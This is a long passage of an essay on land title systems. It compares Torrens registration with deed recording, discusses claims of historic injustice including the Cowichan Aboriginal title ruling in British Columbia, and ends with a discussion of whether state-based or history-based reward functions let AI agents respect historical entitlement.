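| 50% | $800,000 | $866,667 | $100,000 |

Owners with doubtful titles should therefore want to register, and owners with sound titles should prefer to record.

The model probably understates what registration is worth to a family. It assumes an insured owner who loses a home is no worse off than one who keeps it, which leaves out the main reason for letting the current owner stay. It also assumes claims are equally likely under both systems, although a registrar who refuses defective transfers should prevent some of them.

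### The Cook County experiment

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, lost nearly all its land records in the great fire of 1871. From 1897 to 1996, owners there could choose between Torrens registration and deed recording. Miceli and colleagues studied 2,363 sales of commercial and industrial property in the county from 1986–87 and 1990–91. Of the properties, 206, or 8.7%, were on the Torrens register.

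Comparing average prices would have been misleading, because owners had chosen which system to use. If the people with the worst titles registered, their buildings might have sold for less than others even though registration had raised their value. The registered properties were also farther from the centre of Chicago, on average 14 miles against 10 for the others, and had smaller buildings.

Miceli and colleagues dealt with this in two steps. They first estimated how likely each property was to be registered, based on characteristics such as its location, age and lot size. They then used that probability to help explain the sale price, correcting for anything else that might have influenced the owner's choice. Properties were more likely to be registered if more than five registered properties had sold within a mile. The researchers took this as a sign that title problems affect whole neighbourhoods,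 which fits the earlier point that flaws cluster.

For commercial property, the estimated effect of registration on price was positive. For industrial property it was negative. Both were statistically significant.

Despite the negative result, the industrial owners who registered may still have chosen well. According to the estimates, both registered and recorded industrial properties sold for more than they would have under the other system. Registration would have lowered the price of the average factory, but it raised the price of the few that used it, much as the theory predicts.

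Registered commercial buildings sold for more than they would have under recording, but by the same estimates, recorded commercial buildings would also have sold for more if their owners had registered them. Miceli and colleagues call this puzzling because it implies that most commercial owners passed up a gain. One possible explanation is the cost of first registration, which the model leaves out, although it counts the cost of later transfers. That initial cost might have deterred owners whose titles had never caused trouble.

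The estimates also look far too big. Taken literally, the commercial coefficient of 2.12 on the logarithm of price means that registering a typical commercial building would multiply its price by about eight (e^2.12 ≈ 8.3), and the industrial coefficient of −2.37 means that registering a factory would cut its price by about 90%. If the effects were that large, no owner would leave a building on the wrong system. The model also predicts gains of only a fraction of 1% when claims are rare.

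Something other than title is probably affecting the numbers. The presence of registered neighbours is the only factor the researchers used to predict registration but left out of the price equation. If properties in neighbourhoods with many registrations were more or less expensive for some unrelated reason, the researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of registration. The industrial estimate also rests on only about 65 registered sales. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much registration is worth, though it is decent evidence that owners sorted themselves between the systems.

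In a later version published in 2011, Miceli and colleagues summarised the evidence more favourably, as showing that registration raises value once the effects of self-selection are removed. They did not mention a different result for industrial property in that summary.

An earlier study by the same four economists, *Title Systems and Land Values* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2002), found that the Torrens system raised the value of undeveloped land in the county relative to recording, again after controlling for self-selection. In theory vacant land should gain most, because it has no development on it (I is zero) and the claimant can take the whole value. But at a 2% risk, an extra transfer cost of $400 would cancel the gain on a plot with returns of $1 million. Registered transfers in Cook County cost considerably more than recorded ones, which the researchers attribute to understaffing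 and bureaucracy at the registry.

### Three choices instead of two

Arruñada and Garoupa had already criticised the Miceli models in 2004, partly for assuming that the current owner values the land more than the claimant does. Miceli and Sirmans (1995), in *The Economics of Land Transfer and Title Insurance*, had compared registration, which protects the current innocent owner, with a system that protects an earlier owner. If the two owners can bargain easily after the judgment, whoever values the land more will end up with it under either system. If they can't, registration does better when the current owner values the land more, which may not be the case. A family that has just discovered the theft of its farm may want it more than an investor who bought it last year.

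Arruñada and Garoupa also objected that the models ignored differences in what the two systems cost and how well they prevent losses. The 2008 study of Cook County partly answers this objection by allowing for different transfer costs, though it keeps the chance of a claim the same under both systems.

Their third objection was that owners don't have to use a public system. In many places they can keep their deeds private, and the courts will still enforce their rights to some extent. Arruñada and Garoupa call this privacy. It costs nothing but leaves the owner exposed to hidden claims. Recording reduces the expected loss at a modest cost, and registration reduces it further at a higher cost.

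Some invented figures show how this changes the comparison. Suppose an owner who does nothing can expect to lose 5% of the land's value to rival claims. Recording costs $1,000 and cuts the expected loss to 2%, while registration costs $4,000 and cuts it to 0.5%. The table adds each option's expected loss to its price.

| Value of the plot | Privacy | Recording | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $2,200 | $4,300 |
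| $150,000 | $7,500 | $4,000 | $4,750 |
| $500,000 | $25,000 | $11,000 | $6,500 |

If the government sets up a recording office, all three owners will use it. If it sets up a title register instead, the owner of the cheapest plot will find it too expensive and go back to keeping the deed in a drawer, which will leave them $800 worse off than recording would. The middle owner will register, but will pay $750 more in total than with recording. The owner of the most valuable plot will save $4,500.

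Registration is therefore better overall if the country has equal numbers of cheap, middling and expensive plots. If it has three cheap plots and three middling ones for every expensive one, recording is better by $150. Registration compares better as land values rise. Arruñada and Garoupa suggest this could explain why so many developed countries have moved to registration or improved their recording systems.

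Arruñada and Garoupa then added other features of real land markets to their analysis. Title insurance makes recording more attractive for expensive land, where recording's own protection is weakest. Secure owners build more, and buyers who trust a title are less afraid that the seller knows about a hidden claim. Both effects favour registration for land that is on the register, but they also make it more harmful when registration drives cheap land off it. They conclude that theory alone can't settle which system is better.

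Their model also implies that owners may want too much protection. An owner who loses a $500,000 plot to a rightful claimant loses its full value, but the claimant gains the plot. Society loses only the lawyers' fees and the sales that uncertainty prevents, which may be much less than $500,000. Arruñada and Garoupa use this to justify taxing land transactions or setting title filing fees above cost. Like Ellickson's sum, the argument leaves out the value of the land, and it has the same weakness of ignoring which side had a right to the plot.

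They also doubt that much can be learned about other places from Cook County. Where two systems compete in one county, the worst titles may collect in one of them, and people with a stake in the other can lobby against it. This is a good reason not to treat the county's slow Torrens office as typical of registration, but it also makes the study's favourable results less useful for a country choosing a single system. Arruñada and Garoupa admit that their model describes registries at their best, and that a badly run registry can do worse than good recording with insurance.

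### Why a better system may not catch on

Even if everyone would gain from registration, a country that leaves the choice to owners may not get there. Miceli and Kieyah (2003), in *The Economics of Land Title Reform*, explain this by the cost of running a registry. Much of that cost is the same whether it serves a thousand plots or a million, so the cost per plot falls as more owners join:

t(n) = F/n + c,

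where n is the number of plots, F is the fixed cost and c is the cost of handling one more.

Suppose a title register for a county of 100,000 plots has a fixed cost of $30 million, plus $100 for each plot registered. Registering would be worth $4,000 each to the 10,000 owners with bad titles and $500 each to the other 90,000. If everyone joins, each owner pays $400 and comes out ahead. If only the owners with bad titles join, each pays $3,100. They would still be willing to pay that, but an owner with a good title would lose about $2,600 by joining and would lower everyone else's bill only slightly. The register therefore stays small and expensive, which seems to support its critics.

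The government could break the deadlock by charging $400 from the first day and covering the early losses. Miceli and Kieyah point out a flaw in this plan. Suppose 20,000 of the owners with good titles would gain only $200. Including them is worthwhile, because each costs only $100 to serve, but they won't pay $400. The government can't offer them a discount because it can't tell who they are. It could force them to join, but that would leave each of them $200 worse off.

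American experience fits this account fairly well. Registration was voluntary in every state that tried it. In 1978 it covered about 40% of Ramsey County and 35% of Hennepin County in Minnesota, and 18–20% of both Cook County, Illinois, and Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Joseph Janczyk estimated in 1977 that registering all of Cook County would save $76 million after the cost of switching, but Illinois abolished the system instead. England's 1925 legislation made registration compulsory, and most observers judge it a success.

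Factors other than cost per plot probably mattered too. Title insurers and property lawyers, who earned their living from the recording system, opposed Torrens registration. The bankrupt compensation funds that Arruñada and Garoupa blame may have mattered as much as a lack of users. England is an imperfect comparison because the system it replaced was even more cumbersome than American recording, so it had more to gain from registration.

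Voluntary registration can spread unevenly, as it did in Kenya, where the Registered Land Act of 1963 let landholders apply for new titles. By 1999 the share of land registered was 92% in Central Province and 85% in Western Province, but 4% in the Rift Valley and zero in Northeastern Province. Nationally, it was 6% of the land available for registration. Miceli and Kieyah cite related research finding that owners of land with better rainfall were more likely to register. Arruñada and Garoupa's model would predict this, since better-watered land is more valuable and so more worth protecting.

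### How often do the records fail?

HM Land Registry publishes unusually detailed figures on mistakes in the register for England and Wales. It paid £2,441,709 in compensation on 775 claims in the year to March 2026, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). The register holds more than 27 million titles, so the payments came to about nine pence per title.

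| Cause | Claims paid | Amount, including legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 5 | £933,000 |
| Wrong or missing register entries | 80 | £910,000 |
| Mistakes about the extent of a plot | 77 | £361,000 |
| Errors in filed extracts, lost documents and administrative errors | 593 | £204,000 |
| Other | 20 | £33,000 |

More than three-quarters of the claims concerned clerical slips that cost about £340 each. The five fraud claims averaged nearly £190,000.

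The total can jump from one year to the next because there are so few large claims. The largest payment was £580,183, for a forged transfer of a whole property. That is more than all the fraud payments for 2024–25, which HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) puts at less than £400,000 for four claims. The registry identified 86 fraudulent applications that year, among more than 4.4 million.

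American figures come from title insurers. They issued 13.6 million policies in 2025 at an average premium of $1,367, and paid $51 per policy in losses and the cost of handling claims, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. The insurers' trade association, ALTA (2026), reports more than $667 million in claims paid in 2025 on premiums of $18.5 billion, or about 3.6%, and nearly $151 million in claims on $4.5 billion in premiums for the first quarter of 2026.

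The English figure of nine pence and the American figure of $51 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that registration works better. The English figure divides a year's payments by every title on the register, including those of houses that nobody has sold for decades. The American figure divides a year's payments by the policies sold that year, even though many of the claims must come from older policies. Dividing the English payments by the year's 4.6 million applications to change the register gives about 53 pence, which is more comparable to the American figure. But many of those applications are for minor updates, such as a change of name.

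The payments also go to different people for different losses. An American insurer pays a buyer or lender when an old claim defeats their title. In England registration normally defeats the old claim, so the old claimant's loss may never appear in the accounts. The registry pays people harmed by its mistakes, including some who lose their land to an honest buyer, but often pays less than they ask. The claims it settled in 2025–26 had a maximum recorded value of £5.8 million, more than twice what it paid, and it settled another 278 claims without paying anything.

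Australian funds differ again in which losses they cover. New South Wales's Torrens Assurance Fund compensates people who suffer loss through the operation of the land title law and are not at fault, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Annual Report 2024–25*. The NSW Registrar General's *TAF Information Sheet* (2017) lists grounds that include fraud, errors in official searches and losses caused by converting land to Torrens title. A state that is still converting old titles can therefore face claims that a state with a finished register will not, even if both registries are equally careful.

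Low claim payments can also result from spending on prevention. The title insurer First American (2026) argues that American claims are low because title companies find and repair defects before they issue a policy. The company has an interest in defending its premiums, but the argument is sound, since a search that finds a forged deed in time prevents a claim. However, premiums also pay for finding customers. Title agents received or kept about 73% of the industry's operating expenses in 2025, and that money covers both this work and checking deeds.

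The compensation figures also leave out the expense and delay of preventing mistakes in England. HM Land Registry typically sends applicants about 800,000 requests a year for missing or corrected information, which cost the property industry an estimated £17 million, around seven times what the registry paid for mistakes in 2025–26. The registry deals with nearly half of applications within a week, but its backlog stretched back almost 20 months in 2023 and just under nine months by March 2026.

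## Can an old wrong still defeat a settled title?

A registry's accounts of its mistakes leave out land taken before the register opened, because the first entry listed the taker, or a later buyer, as the owner. Much of the land in North America and Australia has this history.

People who want to leave wrongly taken land with its present holder usually argue that the taking happened too long ago. They may mean that time has made the holding just, so the holder owes nobody anything. Or they may mean that the holding is still unjust but that reopening the matter would now do more harm than good, in which case somebody may still owe the victims' heirs money, other land or an apology. The law similarly distinguishes deadlines that end an owner's right from those that end only the power to sue.

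### Hume on long possession

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), listed long possession among the ways people come to own things. He thought time had no power of its own, since nothing real is "produc'd by time". He saw property as a convention that people keep because they couldn't live together without one. The convention favours long possession partly because nobody can trace most things back to their first owner. Hume also thought that facts influence people less as time passes. He wrote that a title that is clear today will seem doubtful in fifty years, even if somebody can still prove every fact behind it.

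Origins become hard to trace as evidence decays, which is a familiar problem. Loss of interest is harder to accept as a reason for letting anyone keep land, because it is more typical of onlookers than of victims, whose families may remember for generations what they lost.

Hume could answer that justice in property depends entirely on convention. If a society's rules give land to the long possessor, the possessor owns it. He took much the same view of governments, most of which began in conquest or usurpation. So he thought time could make a holding just, but only through what people come to accept. Nozick thought people have rights that don't depend on any convention. On his view, Hume explains why most people stop caring about an old wrong, but not why the holding becomes just.

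### The principle Nozick left unfinished

Nozick's theory sets no deadline for correcting past injustices. In the rectification process he sketched, someone would use the facts about past injustices and their effects to estimate what people would own if the injustices had never happened. If the estimate differs from what they own now, society should change the holdings. Since nobody can know exactly what would have happened, he allowed the estimate to use probabilities.

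Suppose a farm now worth $1,000,000 was stolen in 1900. If there is a 60% chance that the family would still have owned it, and a 40% chance that they would have sold it and spent the money, the heirs' expected loss is $600,000. But the 60% is a guess about choices that nobody made. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), doubts that there is any fact about what people would freely have chosen. George Sher argued in 1981 that claims fade with time because what an heir would have had depends more and more on things that the heir and others never did.

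These arguments reduce a claim for lost wealth. They weaken a claim for the farm itself less, because that claim rests on who owned the farm, not on what the owner would have done with it. They also don't give the present holder a better right to the farm.

At the end of his chapter on distributive justice, Nozick suggested that a society might roughly repair past injustice by making its poorest group as well off as possible, assuming that victims of injustice usually end up worse off and that the poorest group today probably contains many of their descendants. This is a current time-slice principle, a kind he had attacked for much of the chapter. He admitted that the example might be implausible, but thought each society would need some "operable rule of thumb" suited to its own history. Such a rule could raise incomes, but it couldn't return a particular piece of land to the people who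 lost it.

### Can a libertarian accept deadlines?

Richard Epstein, a law professor who defended strong property rights on libertarian grounds, tried to justify time limits on claims in "Past and Future" (1986). He based his case on the cost and unreliability of proof, and didn't think the passage of time alone could improve a wrongdoer's title. Courts make mistakes, especially about old events, so a deadline that bars some good claims may also stop many bad ones.

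A deadline for old claims produces fewer wrong results than hearing them whenever the courts' error rate is higher than the share of those claims that are good. Suppose 100 people bring claims about events fifty years ago, and only 10 of the claims are good. If courts decide 30% of the cases wrongly, hearing them all would produce 30 wrong results, 27 of which would take land from its rightful owner. Barring all the claims would produce only 10 wrong results. If good records cut the error rate to 5%, hearing the claims would be better, because it would produce only 5 wrong results.

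Epstein also thought that owners in effect compensate one another. Each gives up old claims to other people's land and no longer has to fear old claims to their own, and everyone spends less on title searches and lawsuits.

Ellickson, who added up costs himself, accused Epstein of turning utilitarian. The charge seems fair. Nozick had described, and rejected, a "utilitarianism of rights" that would violate some people's rights to reduce the total number of violations. A deadline does the same when it overrides the rights of the ten owners with good claims. Epstein later moved in Ellickson's direction, arguing in "The Utilitarian Foundations of Natural Law" (1989) that the traditional rules of property rest on their good consequences.

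The argument about mutual compensation might still rescue the libertarian position, but only if the gains and losses fall on roughly the same people, because people who get something in return for a loss have less to complain about. Homeowners in a suburb plausibly meet this condition, since each of them might have a flaw somewhere in their title. But a people who lost all their land to settlers gain almost nothing when the law cancels old claims, because hardly anyone has an old claim against them.

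### Waldron's waterholes

Waldron argues that a change in circumstances can end an injustice, though the passing of time can't. He imagines several groups living on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust because the invaders already have plenty of water. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the invaded one. Nobody may now keep thirsty people away from the last water, so the invaders have a right to share it. Waldron calls the injustice superseded, because what the invaders are doing was unjust before the drought and no longer is.

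Waldron had the land claims of Māori in New Zealand in mind, among others. When settlers first took land, they may not have needed it enough to justify taking it. Today millions of people live there and have nowhere else to go, so a just division of the land might look quite different from the one the settlers disrupted. He adds that people's claims to land weaken when they have long built their lives around other things, although he thinks this applies less to places such as burial grounds.

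One worry is that thieves will hold on to what they took and wait for a change in circumstances, such as a drought, to justify keeping it. Waldron replies that waiting isn't enough, because circumstances must actually change in a way that affects what justice requires. This is a fair answer, but a settler population can cause much of that change itself by growing.

Supersession also doesn't cancel what the invaders owe the waterhole's owners for wronging them before the drought, when there was plenty of water elsewhere. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues in "Historical Rights and Fair Shares" (1995) that changed circumstances may reduce a historical right without destroying it, leaving the victims entitled to a fair share drawn from the land they lost. The invaders in Waldron's story end up sharing the water, whereas in many real cases the newcomers kept nearly all of the land.

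Waldron makes the best available argument that an old wrong can stop being a wrong. But it supports present holders only if they need the land and the present division is fair, and a court can't learn either fact from a register.

### A village on the Fraser River

Before Europeans arrived, the Cowichan people of Vancouver Island spent summers fishing for salmon at Tl'uqtinus, on the Fraser River in what is now Richmond, near Vancouver. *The Cowichan Decision Explained* (Hickling 2026) describes a permanent settlement of 108 longhouses. In 1853 Governor James Douglas assured the Cowichan that the Queen had told him to treat them with justice and humanity as long as they stayed at peace. Officials tentatively set the village aside as a reserve around 1860. But Richard Moody, the commissioner whom Douglas had told to reserve such settlements, secretly bought part of the site for himself through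 an agent. Between 1871 and 1914 the Crown (the state) granted the village lands to private buyers. According to Hickling, other high officials were among those who acquired land there unlawfully.

The Cowichan sued in 2014. In *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*, decided in August 2025 after a 513-day trial, Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that they hold Aboriginal title to part of the land they claimed. The City of Richmond's *City appeals Cowichan Ruling* puts that part at about 732 acres, or some 40% of the 1,846 acres claimed.

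Aboriginal title is a right to land based on a people's occupation of it before British rule. In British Columbia, claimants must prove that they occupied the land sufficiently and exclusively in 1846, when Britain asserted sovereignty there. Seaman explains in *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area* that they don't have to live there now. The test therefore gives no weight to present possession, on which adverse possession depends. It also uses a fixed date, as medieval English law did with 1189. The Cowichan ruling came 179 years after 1846.

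### Which titles did the judge declare invalid?

All the land had registered owners or belonged to governments. The judge held that fee simple, the ordinary form of full ownership in Canada, can exist on the same land as Aboriginal title. A later judgment in the same case, *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada (Attorney General)* (Young, 2026), reproduces the six declarations she made in 2025. One recognises the Cowichan's Aboriginal title and another their right to fish the river for food. The other four deal with the competing titles.

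| Holder | Land | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Lot 1 in Sections 27 and 22 (except the airport fuel project), Lot 2 in Section 23, Lot 9 in Sections 23 and 26 | Titles "defective and invalid" |
| Canada | Land used for the airport fuel project | Not declared invalid, but Canada must negotiate with the Cowichan |
| City of Richmond | Lot E in Sections 23 and 26, Lot K in Section 27 | Titles "defective and invalid" |
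| City of Richmond | Roads | Not declared invalid, but British Columbia must negotiate |
| Private owners | Their land within the title area | Not challenged or declared invalid, but British Columbia must negotiate |

The judge declared Canada's and Richmond's titles invalid but suspended that declaration for 18 months to allow an orderly transfer of the land. The suspension ends in February 2027, counting from the judgment. She did not suspend the private owners' titles, and the Cowichan had not asked her to cancel them.

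The private owners still have some reason to worry. The judge also declared that the Crown's original grants of fee simple, including those from which private titles descend, unjustifiably infringe the Cowichan's title. According to OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025), she concluded that private titles remain valid unless a later court rules against them or negotiations settle the conflict. Hickling, who defends the ruling, concludes that private titles "remain safe and secure". That goes further than the judge, who left open the possibility that the Cowichan could challenge them in a later suit.

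For now, the Cowichan can't use their title in ways that conflict with a private owner's rights, and the province that granted the land has the duty to settle the conflict. This resembles the view that reopening private titles would be unwise even though the wrong continues, because the family or company stays on the land and the government still owes the Cowichan a remedy.

### Why the four defences failed

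The governments relied on all the main protections for a settled title, but each protection failed for a different reason. Some of those reasons might not apply to a private owner.

**Indefeasibility.** Richmond relied on British Columbia's Land Title Act, a Torrens statute that makes a registered title conclusive evidence of ownership against "the Crown and all other persons". The judge held that the act doesn't apply to Aboriginal title, because it governs interests that come from the Crown and Aboriginal title comes from occupation before the Crown arrived. The province has also never had the power to extinguish Aboriginal title, so it couldn't do so indirectly by stopping the holders from suing. The federal government could have extinguished it before 1982, when the constitution began to protect Aboriginal rights, but the judge found that it had not.

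The grants were also defective from the start. Colonial and provincial land laws prohibited the sale of land set aside for Indigenous people, and the terms on which British Columbia joined Canada limited the province's power to sell the village. A Torrens register is meant to make such early defects harmless. Young accepted that registered titles are still indefeasible against other claims, subject to the usual exceptions. But under her ruling, a buyer in British Columbia can search the whole register and find no trace of an older right to the same land.

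BLG's *Reconciling title* (2025) gives three reasons why the time limits on lawsuits didn't stop the claim. A provincial statute can't prevent a court from ruling on whether the Crown acted constitutionally. Canadian courts also make an exception for Indigenous groups that seek a declaration against the Crown, though the judge noted that this exception may not extend to claims affecting private owners. Finally, she compared the grants to a continuing trespass, which, in a passage quoted by Seaman, creates "a fresh cause of action each day it continues".

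The comparison with trespass is too broad, because it would mean that no claim ever expires. In the earlier formula for a rolling deadline, t − w ≤ L, the year of the wrong, w, would always be the current year. A neighbour's fence is also a trespass that continues every day, yet an owner who leaves it there long enough loses the land behind it. The constitutional reason is much sounder, because otherwise a province could take land unlawfully and then protect itself by passing a short time limit.

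**Laches.** The judge did not find the Cowichan's delay unreasonable, because colonial disruption had made it very hard to sue earlier. From 1927 to 1951, for example, Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for such claims without official permission. The Cowichan's waiting did not amount to accepting the grants. Richmond had also done little in reliance on the delay, since its lots were mostly undeveloped and unoccupied. Canada had also pleaded laches but withdrew the defence before judgment.

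Richmond's defence of good-faith purchase failed because the city hadn't paid real value for the land. It had acquired the lots through tax sales, "largely as a windfall", according to the judgment as quoted by Cassels, a Canadian law firm. Richmond did meet the part of the test that buyers usually find hardest, because it had no notice of the Cowichan's claim when it got the land. Even if the defence had succeeded, the judge would still have weighed the city's position against the Cowichan's.

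British Columbia also tried to raise the defences of laches and good-faith purchase on behalf of the absent private owners. The judge refused, holding that the Crown could not fairly use defences that belonged to other people. BLG thinks private owners may do better with these defences if they are sued. That seems right, at least for someone who paid the market price and built on the land.

British Columbia also argued that the grants were justified, as any government infringement of Aboriginal title must be. The judge accepted that settlement and the endurance of private ownership are important public aims. But she held that the province couldn't justify these grants, because they had gone mostly to absentee speculators and excluded future generations of Cowichan from the land. OKT Law, which welcomes the ruling, finds it hard to imagine that any grant of fee simple on Aboriginal title land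 could pass this test.

The result fits Waldron's argument fairly well for Richmond's empty lots, because nobody loses a home or a livelihood when the city hands them over. It would fit less well if a later court returned land where people live.

### A landowner asks to be heard

Montrose, a group of industrial companies, is the largest private landowner in the area and owns large warehouses on a former landfill there. Its chief executive gave evidence that it had spent more than $300 million on the buildings and owed about $200 million in mortgages on them. He said that after the 2025 ruling, a lender refused to finance another warehouse and a prospective tenant broke off negotiations. Neither the lender nor the tenant gave evidence, but Young assumed for the purposes of the application that Montrose had suffered these effects.

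Nobody had formally told Montrose about the case. In 2017 Canada had asked for an order that private owners receive notice, but another judge, Justice Power, refused because the Cowichan did not seek to cancel the owners' titles. She said owners could raise all their arguments if anyone later sued them. In December 2025 Montrose served an application to join the case and reopen the trial. Canada, British Columbia, Richmond and the port authority agreed that Montrose could join, although Richmond took no position on one issue.

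Montrose argued that a declaration of Aboriginal title affects an owner's ability to sell, borrow against and develop land even if the owner's title stays valid. It cited a New Brunswick appeal ruling that a court could not declare Aboriginal title over private land after the landowners had left the case. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal from that ruling.

The Cowichan replied that they had asked Montrose for nothing, and that any loss in value was a matter between Montrose and the Crown. Chief Cindy Daniels said that their people had tried for almost 150 years to resolve the claim, and that reopening it would be another attempt to displace them. Hume's expectation that old facts lose their influence doesn't hold for them.

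On June 29, 2026, Young dismissed the application as an abuse of process. The governments had already argued four of Montrose's five issues at length and lost. The fifth, how 38 provincial statutes would apply to Montrose's land, was not in dispute in the case. Young found that Montrose had known of the Cowichan's claim since at least 2016. Letting Montrose in would encourage others to wait for a judgment and join only if they disliked the result. She added that Montrose could ask to take part in the appeals.

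These are good reasons not to repeat a 513-day trial. But Montrose is in an awkward position, because one judge decided owners didn't need notice and another faulted Montrose for not acting on what it knew. Justice Power's assurance may also protect owners less after an appeal. If a higher court settles how the two kinds of title fit together, private owners could still argue about their own purchases but would find it hard to challenge the general rule.

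A First Nation chief said the company Montrose had waited too long to challenge Cowichan title (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title*). Montrose lost because of its delay, even though the same case excused a Cowichan delay of more than a century. The two delays are not fully comparable, since Montrose faced no legal barriers like those the Cowichan had met.

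### The appeals

All the parties have appealed, including the Cowichan. As of June 2026, the trial court had not entered its final order. Canada is challenging four of the six findings and continues to defend fee simple titles granted by the Crown, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. British Columbia's attorney general wants the courts to confirm that fee simple ranks above every other title. The province has planned more than $150 million in loan guarantees for private owners, including up to $100 million for Montrose. Premier David Eby said the province might not end up guaranteeing any loans, because banks had told the government that their lending policies had not changed.

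Richmond's mayor, Malcolm Brodie, said the ruling "compromises the entire land title system in British Columbia". UBCM, which represents the province's municipalities, has decided to seek permission to intervene in the appeal. If the ruling stands, other First Nations without treaties may bring similar claims. The judge wrote of "a lot of unfinished business in this province". But each First Nation would have to prove its own occupation in 1846, and Hickling stresses how unusual the corrupt sales at Tl'uqtinus were.

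First Nations are on both sides of the dispute. The Musqueam and Tsawwassen First Nations were defendants and opposed the Cowichan's claim. Daily Hive's *City of Richmond and Musqueam First Nation to appeal Cowichan land ruling* reports that they disputed its history and argued that the Cowichan had once needed permission to fish there. The Musqueam say the ruling gives the Cowichan almost 200 acres more than the main Musqueam reserve. To correct an old wrong, a court must decide who suffered it, and the people best placed to know may disagree.

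Negotiation could settle some of this without another judgment. In the Rising Tide agreement, British Columbia recognised the Haida Nation's title to its land, and the Haida recognised existing fee simple titles. Ambers and Weston (2026), in *All Roads Lead to the Crown*, also emphasise that the two forms of title can coexist. But the judge also held that when their uses conflict, one must yield, and she gave no general rule for deciding which.

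### How delay defeated the Oneidas

The US Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite result in *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005). The Oneidas once had a reservation of about 300,000 acres in New York. From 1795 the state bought much of it without the federal approval the law required. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed the Oneidas to claim damages for land lost this way.

In 1997 and 1998 the tribe bought back some parcels in the city of Sherrill on the open market. It then refused to pay city property tax, arguing that the land was once again part of its sovereign territory. The court ruled against it, eight to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the tribe could not rekindle "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". The tribe had not owned the parcels since 1805, state and local governments had run the area for two centuries, and almost everyone living there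 was now non-Indian.

The Oneidas already owned the parcels in *Sherrill*, so nobody stood to lose any land. The court was worried about the effect on local government if tribes could remove scattered plots from its control. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't arise in the same way when a city gives up a few empty lots. Canadian law also differs in that the constitution protects Aboriginal title, whereas in the United States Congress can extinguish it.

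The two courts treated delay very differently. The British Columbia judge asked what had kept the Cowichan from suing earlier. Ginsburg gave much less attention to the obstacles the Oneidas had faced, although lower federal courts had refused to hear their land claim until the Supreme Court ordered them to in 1974. She did not claim that New York had acquired the land lawfully, and she left the 1985 decision on damages in place. The ruling relied on the disruption that undoing the past would cause, and did not hold that time had made the original purchases just.

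In practice the distinction gave the tribes little. A court that refuses to return land because too many people now depend on it can still order the state to pay for it. But later in 2005 a federal appeals court applied *Sherrill* to money claims as well and threw out an award of almost $248 million to the Cayuga, another New York tribe. That left the Cayuga no better off than if time had made the taking just.

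The Oneidas eventually got about 13,000 acres exempted from local taxes by using a federal law that Ginsburg had pointed to. The law allows the government to hold land in trust for a tribe after considering the effects on its neighbours.

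## Can an AI system's objective respect history by checking present records?

Justice Young heard evidence for 513 days before she ruled on who held title at Tl'uqtinus. An AI agent that buys, sells or stores property for people may have a few seconds to decide who owns something, using whatever records it can read. Whether it can respect historical entitlement depends partly on those records and partly on what its objective scores.

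### Scoring states or scoring histories

Engineers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and gradually learns to collect more of it. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, define two kinds of reward. If S is the set of states the world can be in, the ordinary kind is a function

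R: S → ℝ,

which gives each state a number. The other kind is a function

R: S* → ℝ,

where S* is the set of all finite sequences of states, so the number can depend on everything that has happened so far. Computer scientists call the first kind Markovian. It gives an AI system a state-based objective, and the second kind gives it a history-based objective.

Suppose an agent sees Anna wearing a watch. In one history she bought it from Ben last year, and in another she stole it from him. If the agent can observe no difference between the two scenes, they are the same state s, so a state-based objective must give them the same score, R(s). A history-based objective can give the sale history one point and the theft history none.

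A state-based objective can still penalize theft by the agent, because the agent receives reward at every step and a designer can deduct points when it takes a watch without paying. But this doesn't help with thefts that happened before the agent arrived, or with rewards that should depend on earlier events. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody has asked for it and hasn't yet been served. If the robot's state includes only current requests and deliveries, it may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of requests.

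Sometimes present records cannot show whether a historical condition was met. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. In any given year, the records of earlier readers may have been lost or falsified. The Skinner family in Louisiana had the same difficulty with the years 1858 to 1874. Ngo concedes that the exact physical state of the universe might in theory contain its whole past, but no court or computer can read that state.

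### Tasks that no state-based reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that Markovian rewards, which depend only on the state and the agent's latest action, cannot express some tasks. They considered three ways a designer can set a task: listing the acceptable policies (a policy assigns an action to each state), ranking policies, or ranking whole sequences of states and actions. For each, they found an environment and a task that no Markovian reward can express.

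One of their examples resembles the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine an agent that always walks through two rooms and must leave the light on in exactly one of them. It earns x₁ for leaving the first light on and x₀ for leaving it off, and y₁ or y₀ for the second. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, M, then

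x₁ + y₀ = x₀ + y₁ = M.

Adding the two totals and regrouping gives

(x₁ + y₁) + (x₀ + y₀) = 2M.

The bracketed terms are the totals for leaving both lights on and leaving both off. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies best therefore makes the two unacceptable ones equally good.

This example concerns a pattern across two choices rather than theft or another past wrong, but the remedy is similar. If the agent's state in the second room includes whether it left the first light on, a state-based reward can express the task.

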